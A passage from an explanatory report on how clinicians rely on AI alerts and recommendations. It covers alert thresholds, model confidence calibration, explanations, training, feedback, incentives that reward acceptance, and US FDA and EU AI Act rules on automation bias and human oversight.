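Clinician B in the first table accepted 80% of right advice and 80% of wrong advice. Suppose a hospital coaches B to take alerts more seriously, and B now accepts 95% of both. B's correct responses rise from 68 in 100 to 77 because four-fifths of the advice is right, but B is no better at telling right advice from wrong. If the hospital later buys software that is right only 30% of the time, B will respond correctly to 32 recommendations in 100, compared with 38 without the coaching.

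A measure brings trust closer to accuracy if clinicians accept more of the right advice or reject more of the wrong advice, and the gain on one is larger than any loss on the other. Coaching that makes clinicians accept more of everything may still help patients while the software is good, but it fails this test. An overall acceptance rate would make it look successful.

### Fewer and more certain alerts

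A hospital can raise the risk score at which an alert appears. The table uses the ordinary ward described earlier, where 20 of 1,000 patients have the problem. It adds a hypothetical higher cut-off that catches 60% of those 20 patients instead of 80% but gives far fewer false alerts.

| | Lower cut-off | Higher cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 16 | 12 |
| Missed patients | 4 | 8 |
| False alerts | 98 | 29 |
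| Share of alerts that are correct | 14% | 29% |
| Patients without an alert who have the problem | 1 in 220 | 1 in 120 |

Positive predictive value doubles, and so does the number of missed patients. The hospital should judge this trade-off by the 73 alerts that disappear, of which four (5.5%) were correct. If the threshold for action is 10%, clinicians should not have been acting on those alerts anyway. If the alert only prompts a quick look at the patient, with a threshold of 1%, the hospital has lost four useful warnings.

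This assumes that staff act on every alert. If they act on only half of the true alerts at the lower cut-off, they help 8 patients. They would help more than 8 at the higher cut-off if they acted on over two-thirds of the true alerts there, so a system that detects fewer cases can still help more patients if staff act on a larger share of its alerts.

The response probably would not rise that much at first. In Ancker and colleagues' data, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder for each extra one per visit, but raising the cut-off removes only about one alert for every 14 patients. On that estimate, the lighter load would improve the response by less than 3%. Nearly all of the rise would have to come from clinicians noticing that the alerts had become more accurate, and they would need about 60 alerts with prompt feedback to tell 14% accuracy from 29% with reasonable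 confidence (original calculations). A hospital that raises the cut-off should therefore tell its staff and give them both figures.

Clinicians may also check alerts less carefully when the alerts are more accurate, as in the laboratory studies that Schuler pooled. They may then accept a larger share of the 29 remaining false alerts than they did of the 98, though probably fewer in total.

Health Education England's *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in artificial intelligence (AI)-assisted clinical reasoning*, guidance for health service staff last reviewed in 2023, warns that clinicians under pressure may treat the lack of a flag as a sign of low risk. That inference is nearly twice as likely to be wrong at the higher cut-off, as the last row of the table shows.

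Severity tiers avoid some of this loss. The hospital could show the 41 alerts above the higher cut-off as red pop-ups and the other 73 as yellow notices that nobody has to answer. A clinician who follows red alerts more often than yellow ones would then accept more right advice and less wrong advice, without knowing anything more about the patient. But this works only if the red alerts are more accurate. In Penda's clinics, treatment errors were only modestly more common in cases marked red than in cases marked yellow.

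### Confidence that means something

Software can also state how sure it is of each recommendation. This helps only if its confidence is higher when it is right.

Suppose software is right 80% of the time and labels every recommendation "80% sure". The figure is perfectly calibrated, but it gives a clinician no reason to treat one recommendation differently from another. Now suppose the software gives 95% confidence for half of its recommendations and 65% for the other half, and both figures are accurate. It still makes 20 errors in 100 recommendations, but 17 or 18 of them are in the less certain half, so a clinician with time to check 50 knows which 50 to check. Lee and See used the term "resolution" for how closely trust tracks such differences in reliability. A clinician's trust can hardly have much resolution if the software gives every recommendation the same confidence.

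Current language models do not reliably state confidence that matches their accuracy. Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) tested two small models that answer questions about medical images and state their confidence in *Just how sure are you?*. On the hardest of three sets of questions, one model was right 24% of the time, and the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy was 66 percentage points, so its stated confidence must often have been about 90%.

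The researchers then trained the models to state their confidence more accurately. On the hardest questions, the gap fell from 66 points to 18. But the chance that a right answer carried higher confidence than a wrong one was 51%, about chance level, so the training had lowered confidence in right and wrong answers alike. On the easiest questions, which were the kind used in training, that chance rose from 63% to 93%, which would be very useful to a clinician, although the average gap grew slightly, from 15 points to 18.

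So a developer can truthfully advertise "better calibrated confidence" for a model whose confidence is no help in spotting its mistakes. A hospital should ask for both figures, measured on patients like its own. (Larger models may do better than these two.)

Senoglu and colleagues did not test whether clinicians use an AI's stated confidence well. In an online study by Li and Steyvers, participants learned to use an AI's confidence when it was informative, but they received immediate feedback, which clinicians seldom get.

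Withholding advice when the model's confidence is low is a stricter version of the same measure. In the example above, software that showed only the more certain half of its recommendations would be right 95% of the time, but it would withhold 32 or 33 of its 80 correct recommendations. This is worthwhile if clinicians do well without help in the withheld cases, but not if those are also the cases they are unsure about. A short notice explaining why the software is giving no advice would at least stop doctors from taking the lack of advice as reassurance.

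### Deciding before seeing the advice

In interviews for Health Education England's guidance, which also drew on published research, some people suggested that clinicians record their own opinion before seeing the AI's, then record whether they changed it. A clinician who sees the advice first may never fully form an opinion to compare it with, and may stop looking for contrary evidence once the advice seems reasonable. The drawback, according to the guidance, is that clinicians are more likely to wrongly reject advice they see later.

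Both effects appeared in Fogliato and colleagues' experiment with veterinary radiologists. On findings where experts usually agree, radiologists who decided before seeing the AI's advice did 4 percentage points better when the AI was wrong and 2 points worse when it was right. If the two kinds of error are equally harmful, deciding first improves results overall when the AI is wrong more than a third of the time (original calculation). The experiment had only 19 radiologists, so the break-even point could easily be elsewhere, but deciding first should still protect clinicians from poor software while reducing the benefit of good software.

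Many automatic warnings, such as the clot warning, appear after the clinician has already decided, so the greater danger is that clinicians will rely on them too little. Penda's clinicians were reluctant to change a plan they had explained to the patient, so the best time for a warning may be after the clinician has formed a view but before the patient has heard it.

The interviewees also wanted a permanent record of the clinician's first opinion, the AI's advice and the final decision. This would be more useful than most hospitals' logs, which show that a doctor "accepted" a recommendation to order a test even if the doctor was about to order it anyway. If a hospital recorded first opinions and later checked who was right, it could calculate how often clinicians switched from a wrong answer to a right one, and how often from a right one to a wrong one.

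The record helps a hospital measure over-reliance on AI, but Health Education England notes that it would also be available for internal investigations and legal proceedings. It could therefore lead doctors who already fear legal blame to rely too much on the AI.

### Pauses and reasons

Kostick-Quenet and Gerke (2022), in *AI in the hands of imperfect users*, argue that designers should build prompts for reflection into the software. For a tool that estimates a patient's chance of surviving a year after a procedure, they suggest a few brief questions or a checklist. The experiments they cite to support this proposal come largely from outside medicine, including one on people's choices about privacy settings. The successor to the Pakistani trial tests behavioural nudges on physicians, which is closer to what hospitals need to know.

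In Kostopoulou and colleagues' trial, the early list of diagnoses came with a forced pause. No group saw the list without the pause, so it is unclear how much of the gain in accuracy, if any, came from the pause.

A pause also takes up a lot of staff time when alerts are frequent. At Yale's rate of about 460 sepsis alerts a day, a compulsory 30 seconds for each would take nearly four hours a day. A pause can improve a decision only if there is something to check. Thirty seconds is long enough to see that the patient had a knee replacement three weeks ago, but it won't help a doctor who has been given only a risk score.

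Asking clinicians for a reason only when they override an alert makes rejecting it harder than accepting it, as the warfarin trial showed. A fairer design would require the same effort either way. For example, a doctor could choose one word for the main reason, whether ordering a recommended test or declining it. Hospitals could reserve this for decisions that are hard to undo, because after many alerts clinicians choose even a single word without thinking.

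### Explanations can make wrong advice more convincing

An explanation should let a clinician see when the advice is wrong, but it may only make the advice more persuasive.

In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, dermatologists adopted the model's right answers 43 percentage points more often when a source appeared to support them. When a source appeared to support the model's wrong answer, they also gave up their own right answer for it 57 points more often. The sources may not have caused all of these increases, but a developer who tested only cases where the model was right would have missed the harm.

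That is a danger in this field. In the earlier X-ray experiment in which physicians benefited from explained advice, none of the advice was wrong.

*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) tested an unusually wide range of explanations with 16 clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics. The software showed how a patient's risk had changed from visit to visit, which measurements mattered most, and how the patient compared with similar patients. It also gave a written recommendation. Each clinician worked both with and without the software.

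With the software, the clinicians felt less mental strain and more confidence in their diagnoses, but their accuracy stayed about the same. Zhu and colleagues present the tool as a success, and the reduced strain is a benefit. However, higher confidence with unchanged accuracy is better calibrated only if the clinicians were underconfident before. Sixteen participants are also too few to rule out a moderate change in accuracy in either direction.

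More worrying, senior and junior clinicians used the explanations differently. Senior clinicians explored the data behind the advice, tried to find fault with it, and took slightly longer. Junior clinicians explored less and used the software to organise their thinking. If this pattern is general, the people most likely to catch an error without help are also the ones who check, while inexperienced doctors get a well-ordered argument that may be wrong.

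Zhu and colleagues also cite earlier studies of the usual explanation, a list of the factors that most influenced a prediction. These lists often failed to improve decisions because they gave users more to think about without helping them detect errors. Such explanations may also be untrue. Kostick-Quenet and Gerke quote an earlier paper, which Gerke co-wrote, that calls them "fool's gold". Software often generates them after the prediction, and they may not give the real reason for it. The clinician then feels that the model makes sense but is no better able to judge it.

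This objection is weaker when the clinician can check the stated reason independently. In the metronidazole case, the stool test was in the child's record, and it was a good reason to avoid the drug whether or not it influenced the model. If the test had belonged to another child, citing it would have let the clinician catch the mistake. Similarly, if a clot warning cites the knee replacement and the pulse of 112, a doctor who saw the woman run for the bus can discount the pulse. A warning that reads only "Risk score high, main factors age and heart rate" gives the doctor much less to dispute.

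### Training that includes the software's mistakes

General warnings about AI do not seem to be enough, since planted errors misled the Pakistani physicians despite their course. Health Education England recommends training that helps clinicians recognise their own biases. This is sensible, but doctors also need to know what the software they use gets wrong.

If the software is wrong once in 20 times, a training session of 40 realistic cases will contain about two errors, which is too few to learn from. If half of the cases contain errors, clinicians may leave believing that the software is wrong about half the time. Nourani and colleagues' study of entomologists suggests that such an impression can last. Trainers could include many errors, group them by type, and tell clinicians clearly how rare they are in practice.

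Penda's coaches explained the software's limits, but its training sessions featured cases where the software had succeeded. Such cases teach clinicians to accept warnings but give them no practice in spotting bad ones.

### Feedback, and what it teaches

Feedback on outcomes can lead people to trust a model too much. In an experiment by Jones and colleagues, students who learned from feedback that the model had been right so far then followed its wrong advice more often than students without feedback. Health Education England describes the same risk in hospitals, where users may grow less critical of a tool that works well, particularly if its failures are rare or go unreported.

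Feedback therefore has to show where the software fails as well as how often. A monthly note that the clot warning was right in 20% of cases gives doctors only its average accuracy. Doctors can judge when to believe the warning if the note also gives its accuracy by patient group, such as 35% for patients after surgery and 5% for pregnant patients (both figures are invented).

It also has to include the alerts that clinicians dismissed. In the earlier invented example, a doctor tested 20 of 100 patients with clot warnings and found 12 clots, while 8 of the 80 untested patients also had one. If the hospital follows up a random 20 of those 80, it should find about two clots, which implies about 8 among all 80. Adding the 12 already found, the doctor learns that the warning is right about 20% of the time, not 60% as among the tested patients, and that about one dismissal in ten was a mistake.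 Twenty patients are too few for a precise figure, so a hospital would do better to pool several doctors' alerts.

Silent running makes all of this easier because reviewers can find the typical errors before launch and trainers can use them in their teaching. It also lets a hospital correct a bad cut-off before clinicians form a lasting low opinion of the alerts.

### When a hospital rewards acceptance

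Penda's coaching helped reduce the share of visits left in red, but comparing clinicians on that share rewards them for clearing warnings even when the warnings are wrong.

Judging clinicians by how often they accept alerts is most misleading when many alerts are false. Suppose two clinicians each receive 100 alerts, of which 30 are correct. The first accepts 27 correct alerts and 63 false ones, for an acceptance rate of 90%. The second accepts 24 correct alerts and 10 false ones, for a rate of 34%. But if accepting a correct alert and rejecting a false one both count as correct responses, the first clinician responds correctly to 34 alerts and the second to 84. A manager who praises the first and coaches the second is teaching clinicians to accept alerts whether or not they are correct.

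The first clinician found three more real problems but also acted on 53 more false alerts. If missing a problem is more than about 18 times as harmful as acting on a false alert, that clinician's patients are better off. In that case, the hospital should say so and ask staff to act on every alert, instead of pretending to reward good judgement.

Health Education England suggests that prompts and incentives could help overcome alert fatigue. This could work if the hospital ties them to correct responses. To judge which responses were correct, somebody would have to review a sample of each clinician's alerts, including some the clinician rejected. At 20 alerts each, Penda's 57 clinicians would have needed 1,140 reviews, close to the 1,000 red warnings that six physicians reviewed in the later trial. Even 20 alerts per clinician would reveal only large differences in judgement, so the results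 would be better for coaching clinicians than for ranking them.

An easier safeguard is for managers to also praise clinicians for justified rejections. If staff at the monthly meeting discuss a red warning that a clinical officer was right to ignore, that officer's colleagues learn that they are allowed to ignore one.

### What American rules require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses over-reliance when it decides which software to regulate as a medical device. Its current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), replaced a three-week-old version on 29 January. The guidance describes the agency's thinking and is not binding.

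Under a law passed in 2016, software that advises health professionals is not a device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as electrocardiograms, and it must work from ordinary medical information. It must support a professional's decision without replacing it. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

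The FDA discusses automation bias under the last condition, and uses the term both for following wrong advice and for failing to act because no prompt appeared. Meyer's idea of reliance would predict the second error when a warning system misses a case. The agency reasons that urgency makes the bias worse because users lack the time to consider other information. Software for a "critical, time-sensitive task or decision" therefore cannot meet the condition and remains a device.

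The guidance names an alert for sepsis or stroke as an example. A warning about a clot in the lung would probably count too. Reminders about preventive care and warnings about drug interactions can be exempt from regulation if they meet all four conditions, so the alerts that clinicians override most often may get no FDA review.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a March briefing for industry, explains that the agency now considers urgency only under the last condition, whereas it previously considered it under the third as well. It gives the example of software that predicts a patient's risk of heart trouble from factors such as weight, smoking and blood pressure. The agency does not intend to enforce device rules against this software if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. If the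 same software predicts trouble within the next 24 hours, the agency will regulate it.

The distinction makes sense, since a doctor with a week to decide can check far more than one with a minute. But the guidance relies heavily on explanation. To meet the last condition, it recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and tested the software, and that the software show the relevant facts about the patient and any missing data. This information is useful, but the dermatologists' use of sources suggests that being able to review advice doesn't mean being able to find its errors. The guidance says only that some developers "may need to perform usability testing".

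The guidance also does not specify what evidence a sepsis alert needs once it counts as a device, because other rules cover those requirements. FDA is taking comments until October 2026 on *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on how to assess and monitor devices built on models that generate text or images. The paper proposes no policy. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency plans to draft advice on generative AI over the coming year and to finalise its guidance on AI-enabled devices.

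### The European duty of human oversight

The EU's AI Act places a duty on the makers of high-risk systems, including AI-enabled medical devices. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, as amended in July 2026, makers must supply a system in a way that lets the people overseeing it understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output in any particular situation. Makers must also enable those people to "remain aware" of automation bias, especially when the system gives recommendations for human decisions.

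The awareness requirement is easy to meet, and the Pakistani physicians had probably heard more about the failings of language models than most doctors ever will. Clinicians are also used to having the power to override, and already override most drug warnings. The duty to help users understand what the system can and cannot do is more demanding. A maker could meet it with the kind of local accuracy figures and examples of errors described above.

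Article 14 mentions over-reliance but not under-reliance, which was by far the more common error in the Kenyan trial. A maker who addressed only over-reliance could add warnings that make clinicians more suspicious of every recommendation, and some patients would be worse off.

The law firm Taylor Wessing reports that the AI Act's high-risk rules will apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Industry groups wanted device law alone to govern these products, but the final compromise kept them under both device law and the AI Act. However, the amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets the Commission limit particular AI Act requirements where device law already gives equal protection.

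The same law softens a separate duty on training. Hospitals and other organisations that use AI previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about it. Now they have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge. A general online course might satisfy this duty, but a session on the mistakes made by the hospital's own sepsis alert would be more likely to change what nurses do.
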